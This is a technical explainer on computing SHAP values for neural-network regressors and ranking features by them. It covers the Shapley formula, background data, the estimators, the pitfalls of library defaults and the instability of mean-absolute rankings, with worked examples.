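# Ranking the inputs of black-box regressors with SHAP, and when the rankings are unstable

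## What a SHAP value is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a single prediction of a trained model among the model's inputs. Each input gets a number, its SHAP value, in the same units as the prediction. The value is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction over a chosen set of reference rows.

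The usual starting point is a table, such as the one used in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), which has 442 rows, one for each diabetes patient. Ten columns hold age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and another records how far the disease had progressed a year later. Suppose someone trains a regressor (a model that predicts a number) to estimate progression using the other ten columns as features. Once the model predicts tolerably well, people want to know which features matter. If it is linear, its coefficients give at least a partial answer. A neural network, however, may have many thousands of weights, and no single weight measures the effect of blood pressure. The remaining option is to change the inputs and watch the output, which Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With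 SHAP*, compares to pressing buttons on a game controller and seeing what the fighter on the screen does.

SHAP does this with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to work out what each player in a cooperative game can expect to get from taking part. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions of classifiers, models that predict a category, in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), and extended this to regressors in a paper that appeared online in 2013. Lundberg and Lee extended this line of work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which showed that six existing explanation methods all had the same additive form. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate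 SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) calls SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science, with examples from fields including geoscience, chemistry and psychiatry.

### The Shapley formula

To measure what a feature contributes, one has to look at what it adds to every possible set of the other features, including the empty set. Hiding only that feature and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss its contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certainly 1, so each input scores zero even though together they determine the result.

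Game theory supplies the vocabulary. A *coalition* is a subset of the features that one treats as known while treating the others as absent. A *value function* $v$ gives each coalition $S$ a number: what one takes the model to predict when only the features in $S$ are known. If $N$ is the full set of $n$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

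The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the probability that, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The features in $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Multiplying these gives the number of orders in which exactly $S$ comes before $i$, and dividing by the $n!$ possible orders gives the probability. The whole sum is therefore the average amount that $i$ adds, taken over all orders.

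A coalition's weight depends on its size. Each *size* gets the same total weight, $1/n$, which the coalitions of that size share equally. With ten features, the empty coalition gets a tenth of the total weight, as much as all 126 coalitions of four other features combined.

Shapley himself used the random-order description. One example in Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two people each own a right-hand glove and a third owns a left-hand one. They arrive in random order, and each is credited with the value their arrival adds. A given right-glove owner completes a pair only by arriving second, just after the left-glove owner, which happens in one of the six orders. The left-glove owner completes a pair in every order except the two in which he arrives first.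 The shares are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of a dollar. The right-glove owners get small shares because their gloves are substitutes, but they still get something. The same averaging fixes the OR example. If an unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer with both hidden is 3/4. That leaves 1/4 to divide, and each input gets 1/8.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four properties. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the total to be divided. This holds because, in any one order, each step begins where the last one ended, so the additions run from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$. *Symmetry* means that two features have equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition of the others. The *null player* property means that a feature has a share of zero if it adds nothing to any coalition. *Additivity* means that if one value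 function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under those two. So if two networks' outputs are added together, their SHAP values add too, provided the reference rows are the same.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Sobolev explains in *Shapley value* that Shapley's original list had only three axioms, because one covered both efficiency and the null player. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different list. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency. Their "consistency" requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition.

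A model with two inputs is small enough to work through completely. Take

$$f(a,b)=2a+b+ab,$$

and explain its prediction at $a=1$, $b=1$, which is 4. Let an absent input take the value 0, so that the baseline is the point $(0,0)$, where $f$ is 0. The value function then has four entries: $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{a\})=f(1,0)=2$, $v(\{b\})=f(0,1)=1$ and $v(\{a,b\})=f(1,1)=4$. There are only two orders in which to reveal the inputs.

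| Order | Added by a | Added by b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 | 2 |
| b, then a | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The shares are 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to 4. Two simpler methods give the wrong total. Switching on each input alone gives 2 and 1, which sum to 3, and switching each one off from the full prediction gives 3 and 2, which sum to 5. The totals are wrong because of the product term $ab$, which equals 1 at this point and appears only when both inputs are present. The first method omits it and the second counts it twice. Shapley's rule splits it equally, so the share of $a$ is 2 + 0.5 and the share of $b$ is 1 + 0.5.

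Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that this even split is general. The Shapley value always divides each interaction equally among the features that take part in it, on the reasoning that the interaction would not exist if any one of them were missing. Whether that is the right division is less clear. At the point $(3,1)$ the product term is worth 3, and each input still gets half of it, though $a$ is now three times as far from the baseline as $b$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises a version of this objection. If a value function is zero for every coalition except the full one, all features get identical shares, whatever their values. The paper concludes that Shapley values match ordinary intuitions about importance well when a model is additive, but that the same match should not be expected for every other kind of model. Neural networks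 are seldom additive, so this caution applies to them.

### Absent features and the background dataset

In the two-input example, an absent input took the value 0. Every use of SHAP requires a similar choice, because a regressor with ten inputs needs ten numbers to return a prediction and has no way to treat one of them, such as blood pressure, as unknown.

Shapley's theorem specifies how to divide the total once the value function is fixed, but it applies equally well to any value function, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Sundararajan and Najmi list half a dozen ways researchers had already applied the Shapley value to single predictions, with different treatments of absent features and sometimes very different results. They argue that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is perhaps too harsh, since the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing a given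 total. But it cannot justify a particular set of SHAP values without a separate defense of the value function used.

One option is to train a separate model for each coalition, using only the features in it, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in their earliest work. The number of models doubles with every added feature, and the shares describe the whole family of models rather than the one being explained. Another option is to replace absent features with the values in a single reference row, as the worked case did with $(0,0)$. This is exact and takes little computation, but it requires choosing a row. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for starting from the model's average output instead, because a single reference input can be arbitrary.

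The common practice is to use many reference rows and average over them. These rows form the *background dataset*, often a sample of the training data. SHAP's *API Reference*, the documentation of the software library that most people use, describes its standard treatment of absent columns as "integrating over the given background dataset". Write $x$ for the row to explain and $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(m)}$ for the background rows. The *marginal value function* is

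$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. In words: take the values of the known features from the explained row, take all the other values from a background row, run the model on this composite row, repeat for every background row, and average the outputs. With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over the background. With all of them known, $v(N)$ is simply $f(x)$. By efficiency, the SHAP values of a row must add up to the difference between the two.

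The two-input model shows how strongly SHAP values depend on the background. The model is still $f=2a+b+ab$ and the explained point is still $(1,1)$, but the background now consists of two rows, $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The average background prediction is 2, because $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(2,0)=4$. Knowing only $a$ gives $f(1,0)=2$ for both rows. Knowing only $b$ gives the average of $f(0,1)=1$ and $f(2,1)=7$, which is 4. Knowing both also gives 4. Revealing $a$ therefore adds nothing in either order, and revealing $b$ adds 2 in both. The SHAP values are 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, compared with 2.5 and 1.5 under the single baseline. The value for $a$ is now 0 because SHAP measures a feature's value against the background, and $a=1$ lies exactly halfway between the two background values of $a$.

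SHAP values computed with this value function are *marginal SHAP* values. Much of the literature calls them "interventional", a slightly unfortunate word because the intervention is only on the model's input. Lundberg and Lee's own definition, conditional SHAP, instead filled in absent features with values that are probable given the known ones. To make the computation easier, they then assumed that the features are independent, which makes the two rules equivalent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the marginal form is more widely used because sampling from conditional distributions is difficult. Its drawback is that a composite row can combine values that never occur together in the data, and the model still has to return a prediction for it.

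### Linear models

For a linear regressor the whole construction collapses into one short expression. Let

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n,$$

and consider what happens when feature $j$ joins some coalition $S$. In each composite row, the background value $z_j^{(k)}$ gives way to the explained value $x_j$, and every other entry stays as it was. The prediction for that row therefore changes by $\beta_j(x_j-z_j^{(k)})$. Averaged over the background, the change is $\beta_j(x_j-\bar z_j)$, where $\bar z_j$ is the background mean of feature $j$. Nothing in this expression depends on $S$. The feature adds the same amount to every coalition, the weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1, and so

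$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar z_j).$$

In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean, that is, the value minus the mean. The formula holds however strongly the features are correlated, because the marginal rule ignores correlation.

*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) illustrates feature contributions with $f=2x_1-3x_2+4$, where both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and so have mean zero. At the point $(1/2,\,1/3)$, the contributions are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the prediction is 4, exactly the average. SHAP values can thus show that a prediction is ordinary because two features have large opposing effects, which the prediction alone would not reveal.

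In a more realistic case, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the diabetes table with Lasso regression, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only three features had nonzero coefficients: body mass index (399), one of the serum measurements (291), and blood pressure (4.9). The columns of this dataset are rescaled so that one standard deviation is a little under 0.05. For a patient whose body mass index is 0.05 above the background mean, the SHAP value of that feature is about 20 points of disease progression, where the average is roughly 154. The same difference in blood pressure gives a SHAP value of about a quarter of a point. The other seven features are null players, and their marginal SHAP values are zero for every patient.

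We can compare the coefficients directly here only because all the columns share a scale. Changing a feature's units changes its coefficient but not its SHAP value. For example, converting a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides the coefficient by 1.8 and multiplies the distance from the mean by 1.8, so their product, the SHAP value, is unchanged.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the formula uses the intercept as the starting point to which the SHAP values are added, but it should use the average prediction over the background. The two are equal when the features have mean zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, but not in general.

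There is no such shortcut for a neural network, because what a feature adds usually differs from one coalition to the next. The number of coalitions doubles with each feature, so the ten columns of the diabetes table give 1,024, and a table with thirty columns gives more than a billion. Each coalition requires its own average over the background rows, so software for neural networks generally estimates SHAP values instead of computing the full sum.

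## How SHAP values are computed for a neural network

With $n$ features and $m$ background rows, computing the exact SHAP values of a single prediction takes about $2^n\times m$ model calls. With 100 background rows, that is 102,400 calls for ten features and about 107 billion for thirty. A network that returns a million predictions per second would need a tenth of a second for ten features and thirty hours for thirty features. A ranking also needs SHAP values for many rows. For a thousand rows, the same network would need under two minutes with ten features and 3.4 years with thirty.

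No known method avoids this growth in general. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that exact computation is #P-hard for neural networks, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem when even finding one may be hard. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier. When there are few features, one can evaluate every coalition. The documentation of SHAP's ExactExplainer recommends this when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background. The tool orders the coalitions to minimize changes from one to the next, which saves some repeated calls but doesn't reduce the number of coalitions.

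For larger tables, people use estimators. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP evaluate a selection of coalitions, treating the network as a black box. With enough coalitions, both reach the exact value. DeepSHAP and the gradient explainer use the network's internal structure. They are usually much faster, but they generally don't converge to the Shapley value. All four are normally used to estimate marginal SHAP.

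### Permutation sampling

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, so we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, the procedure starts from the average background prediction and switches the features one by one from their background values to their values in the explained row. After each switch, it runs the model on every modified background row and credits the change in the average prediction to the feature just switched.

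Estimating SHAP values from random input orders only requires being able to call the model. Each order is drawn uniformly from all possible orders, so the estimate is correct on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. If the background rows stay fixed, only the choice of orders is random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's original version also drew a background row at random each time. SHAP's SamplingExplainer extends that version, and because it samples from the background rather than using every row, a user can give it the whole training set.

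SHAP's PermutationExplainer goes through each random feature order forward and then in reverse. If the model's interactions involve at most two features at a time, one such cycle gives the exact SHAP values. In each pass, the interaction effect of a pair goes to whichever feature is added second. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so averaging the two passes splits the effect evenly, as the Shapley value requires.

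One forward and one reverse pass are not generally enough to compute exact shares when there are three-way interactions. For example, if $f=abc$ is explained at $(1,1,1)$ with absent inputs set to 0, the prediction rises from 0 to 1 only when the last input is added. By symmetry, each input's exact share is 1/3. But if the order is a, b, c, the forward pass assigns everything to $c$ and the reverse pass assigns everything to $a$, so the estimates after one cycle are 1/2 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$. More cycles put other inputs in the middle, and the estimates slowly even out. The standard error of each share is still about 0.075 after ten cycles, more than a fifth of the share itself, and about 0.024 after a hundred. A single explanation will therefore usually rank three inputs that should tie, and a different seed can change the order.

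The shares add up to the correct total, and a feature the model ignores gets exactly zero, however few orders one draws, because both properties hold within each order.

A cycle takes $2(n+1)$ model evaluations per background row, where $n$ is the number of features. Ten cycles with 100 background rows take 22,000 evaluations for ten features and 62,000 for thirty. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature.

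The user has to decide when to stop sampling. The R function *permshap* keeps sampling until the values are sufficiently precise and returns a standard error for each. According to the algorithm description from ModelOriented, a collection of R packages, the Python library uses a similar scheme but provides neither standard errors nor early stopping. A Python user can roughly estimate the error by repeating the calculation with several seeds.

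### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. Imagine a table with one row per coalition. It has a column for each feature, which holds 1 if the feature is in the coalition and 0 if it is absent, and a last column with the coalition's value $v(S)$. The method fits the linear model

$$g(S)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

to this table by weighted least squares, and the coefficients are the SHAP values. The weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

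$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match $v$ exactly on both. This makes $\phi_0=v(\varnothing)$ and the sum of the other coefficients $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every coalition in the table, the coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME, an earlier explanation method, fits a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb, and its coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values.

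The model $f=2a+b+ab$ at the point $(1,1)$, with absent inputs set to 0, has exact SHAP values of 2.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$. The regression has only two coalitions left to fit, $\{a\}$ with value 2 and $\{b\}$ with value 1, and they have equal weights. The coefficients must sum to 4. Coefficients of 2 and 1 would fit both coalitions but sum to only 3. The least-squares solution therefore adds 0.5 to each, which gives the exact values of 2.5 and 1.5.

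With more features, the weights become very uneven. For ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The 20 coalitions of size one or nine are under 2 percent of the 1,022 in the regression but have 39 percent of the total weight. An implementation that cannot evaluate every coalition can therefore start with the smallest and largest ones and draw the rest at random. *kernelshap*, an R implementation, combines exact calculation and sampling in this general way for tables with more than eight features, and draws each sampled coalition together with its complement.

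To see what a small budget does, add a fourth input $d$ to the product model, one that the model ignores. The function is still $abc$, explained at a point where all four inputs are 1. Solving the regression with more and more of the 14 coalitions gives these shares:

| Coalitions in the regression | Share of a, b and c, each | Share of d |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} and their complements | 0.5 | −0.5 |
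| All those of size one or three | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| All 14 | 0.333 | 0 |

In the first row, $d$ has a SHAP value as large as those of the inputs that determine the model's output, even though $d$ has no effect. KernelSHAP's output wouldn't reveal this error, because the method forces the shares to sum to 1 whatever the budget. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are right. Permutation sampling would have given $d$ exactly zero from the first order on, whereas KernelSHAP does so only when the coalitions in the regression balance out.

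The estimate depends on a random draw of coalitions, and it converges to the exact value as the sample grows toward the full set. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with permutation-style sampling on two decision trees, one using all ten of its inputs and the other only three of a hundred. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP came closer to the true value for the same number of model calls, most clearly when they added a penalty that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. This is good evidence for sparse models, like the tree with 97 unused inputs, but much weaker evidence for a neural network that makes some use of every column. The test also tracked only one feature of one prediction in each tree.

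LeverageSHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how strongly a single data point can influence a least-squares fit. In this regression, a coalition's score is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so every size is drawn equally often. Sampling in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights favours very small and very large coalitions.

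### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids coalitions altogether. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares what each neuron does for the explained row with what it does for a reference row. Suppose a neuron receives the weighted sum $h$ of its inputs and outputs $g(h)$, where $g$ is the activation function. Let $h'$ be the same sum for the reference row $z$. The neuron has a single summed input, so the whole change in its output, $g(h)-g(h')$, belongs to that sum. DeepSHAP then divides the change among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the sum:

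$$\phi_i=\frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}\;w_i\,(x_i-z_i).$$

The fraction, called the neuron's *multiplier*, is the average slope of the activation function between the two states. In a network with many layers, the method multiplies the slopes and weights along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products for all the paths, as the chain rule does with derivatives. One backward pass computes the shares of all the features.

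Dividing the change in proportion is exact if the network is linear. Otherwise it is an approximation, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) acknowledge in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They argue that it is faster and guarantees that the shares sum to the right total.

The approximation can be poor even in a tiny network. Consider

$$f=\max(0,\;2a-3b)+0.5\,c,$$

which has one neuron with the common ReLU activation (negative sums become 0) and one direct connection. Explain the point $(1,1,1)$ against a reference row of zeros. The neuron's sum is 0 for the reference row and −1 for the explained row, so its output is 0 both times. Its multiplier is 0, and DeepSHAP gives 0 to $a$, 0 to $b$ and 0.5 to $c$. The exact calculation is different. Revealing $a$ first raises the prediction by 2, and revealing $b$ afterwards lowers it by 2. If $b$ comes first, neither has any effect.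 The SHAP values are therefore 1 for $a$, −1 for $b$ and 0.5 for $c$. By size, $c$ is last in the exact result and first in DeepSHAP's. Both sets of shares sum to 0.5, as they should.

DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases like this. It groups the positive and negative contributions to a neuron's sum separately, computes the exact Shapley values of the two groups, and then divides each group's share among its members in proportion to their contributions. In the example, each group has one member, and the rule recovers 1 and −1. Chen and colleagues tested a modified version on a single ReLU neuron with four inputs, comparing its results with the exact values at 100 random points. The modified rule was far more accurate than the proportional one and a little more accurate than the original RevealCancel. They still used the simpler proportional rule in most of their other experiments.

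Lundberg and Lee's first version of DeepSHAP used a single reference, the mean of the inputs. Chen and colleagues proved that the shares should instead be computed against each background row separately and then averaged. This follows from additivity, since the marginal value function is an average of value functions that each use one row. More background rows make this average more precise, but they don't reduce the error within each row, so DeepSHAP doesn't converge to the Shapley value.

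DeepSHAP has no randomness once the background rows are fixed, so a second run gives the same ranking. In a simulated regression task with 60 features in tightly correlated groups of three, Chen and colleagues compared it with KernelSHAP and the older sampling method. The model was a neural network that fed its outputs into a set of decision trees. They set all features to their means, restored them one at a time from the largest SHAP value to the smallest, and measured how quickly the model's accuracy recovered. DeepSHAP did slightly better, which they attributed partly to sampling noise in the other two methods. This test measures how useful the order is for recovering predictions, not how close the values are to exact SHAP values. A repeatable ranking can also be wrong, as in the ReLU example, where DeepSHAP would return the same incorrect order every time.

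### The gradient explainer

The gradient explainer also starts from a background row $z$ and the explained row $x$, but it moves all the features together along the straight line between them. At each point on the line, the derivative of the network with respect to a feature measures how much a small further change in that feature would move the prediction. The share of feature $i$ is the average derivative along the line times the distance the feature travels:

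$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i-z_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z+\alpha(x-z)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a position between 0 and 1 on the line, and the expectation is over positions and background rows. SHAP's GradientExplainer documentation calls these values expected gradients. With a single fixed reference row, they are known as integrated gradients.

The gradient method requires a differentiable model. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to games with infinitely many players. It treats each feature as arriving in tiny portions, mixed evenly with those of the other features, instead of all at once. The two values agree for some models, such as $2a+b+ab$ at $(1,1)$ with the reference at zero, where averaging the gradient along the line between the two points also gives 2.5 to $a$ and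 1.5 to $b$. They differ for $a^2b$ at the same point. Shapley's rule gives each input 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other, while the gradient method gives 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$. It is debatable which value describes the model better, but a reader who expects SHAP values should know that the gradient method estimates a different quantity.

In the ReLU example, the gradient method fails in the same way as DeepSHAP. The neuron's sum is negative all along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so its derivative is zero and $a$ and $b$ get zero attribution, however many samples are taken. Averaging over a varied background helps here because lines from other starting points cross the region where the neuron is active, but it does not make the two definitions equal.

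The estimator randomly samples background rows and positions on the line, and can also apply random smoothing. The library takes 200 samples by default, and a user can fix the seed or ask for the variances of the estimates. Unlike the other estimators, this one produces shares that sum to the prediction difference only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so a gap between the two is a usable sign that 200 samples were too few.

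### Defaults that can alter a ranking

For one explained row and 100 background rows, these are the numbers of model evaluations:

| Method | 10 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 102,400 | about 107 billion |
| Permutation sampling, ten cycles | 22,000 | 62,000 |
| KernelSHAP, default budget | about 102,000 | about 211,000 |
| DeepSHAP | 100 backward passes | 100 backward passes |
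| Gradient explainer, default samples | 200 gradients | 200 gradients |

The KernelSHAP row follows from a default in SHAP's KernelExplainer, which evaluates $2n+2048$ coalitions per prediction for $n$ features. This budget covers every coalition for up to eleven features, about half of them for twelve, and about two in a million for thirty. A user who adds features to a dataset can therefore go from exact values to rough estimates without changing the code.

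KernelExplainer's default regularisation affects a ranking more directly. Since version 0.47.0 of the library, from March 2025, the default has been "num_features(10)", which selects the top ten features for each prediction and leaves the others out of the final regression. The omitted features get SHAP values of zero, and their share goes to the remaining ten because the values must still sum to the same total.

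Suppose a table has thirty columns, and one feature has a SHAP value of size 1 in every row but always ranks eleventh. Another feature has a value of size 3 in one row out of five, where it ranks in the top ten, and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the rows, the first feature should score 1 and the second 0.6. The default setting keeps only the top ten features in each row, so the first scores 0 and ranks level with columns the model ignores. The ranking therefore understates features with a steady moderate effect relative to those with an occasional large one. Raising the number of features kept to the full count of columns avoids the problem.

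The earlier default was an automatic rule that dropped features by a statistical criterion only when the budget covered less than a fifth of the possible coalitions. With the default budget, it kept every feature in tables of up to thirteen features. The new default makes no such exception, so the same network and script can give different rankings after the upgrade for a table with eleven, twelve or thirteen columns. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) do not list the change under version 0.47.0; it appears only in the function's own documentation. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documents a tool in Alibi, another Python library, that wraps SHAP's KernelExplainer. The tool therefore has the same default budget, and its documentation still lists the automatic rule among the options.

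The library may also use fewer background rows than the user supplied. SHAP's Independent masker, the component that fills in absent features, keeps at most 100 rows by default and discards the rest at random. A user who passes 5,000 training rows would therefore be wrong to report a background of 5,000, and the random selection affects every SHAP value. Earlier versions discarded the rows without notice. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, logs a message, but at a level that Python does not normally display. For DeepSHAP, the documentation of SHAP's DeepExplainer recommends 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen background rows, because the amount of computation rises in proportion to their number.

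DeepExplainer also checks by default that the shares of each prediction add up, which catches faults such as a layer type that the software handles wrongly. The check cannot catch the error in the ReLU example, because the shares there have the right sum even though they put the inputs in the wrong order.

The library's general interface chooses the estimator automatically unless the user names one. If a paper reports only that it "used SHAP", readers can't tell which of these methods produced the ranking. The version number is also worth reporting, because the release notes for version 0.52.0 mention a correction to how PermutationExplainer calculates its budget.

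### How close the estimates come

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact values, which for neural networks used to be available only when the table was small. One solution was to build networks whose exact values are easy to compute. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) assembled a network from small modules that each depend on only a few inputs, usually two to four. Each module has few coalitions, so it can compute its own Shapley values by brute force, and adding these up across modules gives exact values for the whole network. This holds only for their shallow design, which has one layer of modules. With several layers, the values still summed to the right total but were no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values. The method also doesn't help someone who has already trained an ordinary network.

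VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, works on ordinary networks. It uses ideas from neural network verification, which develops ways to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. The algorithm starts with all coalitions in a single group and computes a lower and an upper bound on what a feature can add to any of them. It then splits the group by whether a coalition contains another chosen feature, bounds each part separately, and keeps splitting where the bounds are loose. Each group has a known total weight in the Shapley formula, so weighting the groups' bounds and adding them gives bounds on the SHAP value.

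The ReLU example shows how the algorithm avoids evaluating every coalition separately. Input $a$ adds 2 to a coalition without $b$ and 0 to a coalition with $b$, so the first bounds on its SHAP value can be no tighter than 0 and 2. Splitting on $b$ gives two groups, each with half the weight, and the contribution of $a$ is constant within each group. Its SHAP value is therefore exactly $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot0=1$. The algorithm doesn't need to split on $c$, because $c$ doesn't change what $a$ adds. In a large network, one such shortcut can handle millions of coalitions. For a linear model, the algorithm finishes in its first step.

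Boetius and colleagues trained networks on public tables, most of them classification tasks, and explained ten test rows from each against 100 background rows. Up to about a million coalitions ($2^{20}$), the SHAP library's full enumeration was faster than VeriSHAP, taking 4 seconds on one table compared with 18. Beyond that size, enumeration ran out of GPU memory, while VeriSHAP found exact values for tables with up to 25 features, or about 33 million coalitions. Its median time at 25 features was 316 seconds. For some bigger tables, with up to 60 features and $2^{60}$ coalitions, it produced only bounds within the ten-minute limit.

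The number of features is a poor guide to how hard SHAP values are to compute. The algorithm took 13 seconds to compute bounds within 10 percent of the network's output for the 60-feature table, but it failed on three tables with fewer features. For one image classifier with $2^{64}$ coalitions of image regions, it found exact values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across huge groups of coalitions.

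Bounds of 10 percent may also be too loose to rank most features. If a network predicts 100 for some row, each SHAP value is known to within 10 either way. When sixty features share the total, most of their values are probably smaller than that, so the bounds may identify one or two dominant features and leave the rest unordered. At thirty features, one of the tables reached bounds of 1 percent in a little over five minutes per row, which would separate many more features. But a ranking averages over hundreds or thousands of rows, and a thousand rows would take three and a half days at that rate.

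At present, VeriSHAP's more practical use is to check the estimators. On three tables with known exact values, Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with larger and larger samples until it ran out of memory. They repeated each run 100 times and recorded the largest error for any feature. KernelSHAP was less accurate than VeriSHAP even at the largest sample size. A single KernelSHAP run was much faster, but its error can't be judged from that run alone, and the 100 repetitions needed to see the spread took longer than the exact calculation on two of the three tables.

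A second test compared the estimators' mean squared error, again over 100 runs. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, in line with earlier results on smaller problems. TreeMSR, a recent method that uses decision trees in the estimation, did well on some tables and badly on others. This test replaced the background dataset with a single row, the mean of the data, so each coalition needed one model call instead of a hundred. That also changed the quantity being estimated. Averaging over many rows can weaken some interactions and reveal others that a single baseline does not show, and how hard a SHAP value is to estimate depends on the interactions. LeverageSHAP's advantage may well carry over to an ordinary background of 100 rows, since its way of choosing coalitions does not depend on the background, but this comparison did not test that.

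## From single predictions to a ranking

SHAP gives every feature a separate value for every explained row, but a ranking needs one number per feature. The usual way to get it is to drop the signs and average. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for row $x$, and the explained sample consists of the rows $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$, then the feature's *mean absolute SHAP* is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_j(x^{(r)})\bigr|.$$

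Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how practitioners sort features by this number, focus on those at the top and often discard those at the bottom. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) give the other common summary as mean squared SHAP, which averages the squared SHAP values.

### What the average leaves out

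The ranking averages absolute SHAP values because positive and negative values would cancel. For a linear model explained on its own background rows, the signed values of every feature average exactly zero. However, the absolute values don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction when it is large.

The average also hides interactions. Suppose two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the additive model $f=(a+b)/2$, each input has a SHAP value of ½ or −½ in every row, so both have a mean absolute SHAP of ½. In the model $f=ab$, knowing only one input doesn't change the average prediction. The formula splits the product equally between the inputs, so both again have a mean absolute SHAP of ½, and the two models produce identical bar charts.

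Averaging SHAP values across rows gives little weight to effects confined to a few rows. A feature with a SHAP value of 10 in one row out of a hundred, and 0 elsewhere, has a mean of 0.1, so it ranks below a feature with a value of 0.2 in every row. Ranking by mean squared SHAP reverses the order, with scores of 1 and 0.04.

Other summaries recover some of this information. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values, which shows the direction of the effect. It also reports the harmonic mean of the feature's ranks across rows, which favours features that sometimes rank at the top. A feature that ranks first in half the rows and tenth in the rest scores 1.8, ahead of one that always ranks third and scores 3.

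### The linear case

For a linear regressor, where $\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\bar z_j)$, the average has a simple form. If $x_j$ follows a normal distribution centred on the background mean, with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, then

$$I_j=|\beta_j|\,\mathbb{E}|x_j-\bar z_j|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j\approx 0.798\,|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j.$$

The factor 0.798 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. When all the features are normally distributed, they share this factor, so mean absolute SHAP ranks them by the size of their standardized coefficients. In the Lasso model of diabetes progression, body mass index, the serum measurement and blood pressure would score about 15, 11 and 0.2 points if the features were normally distributed.

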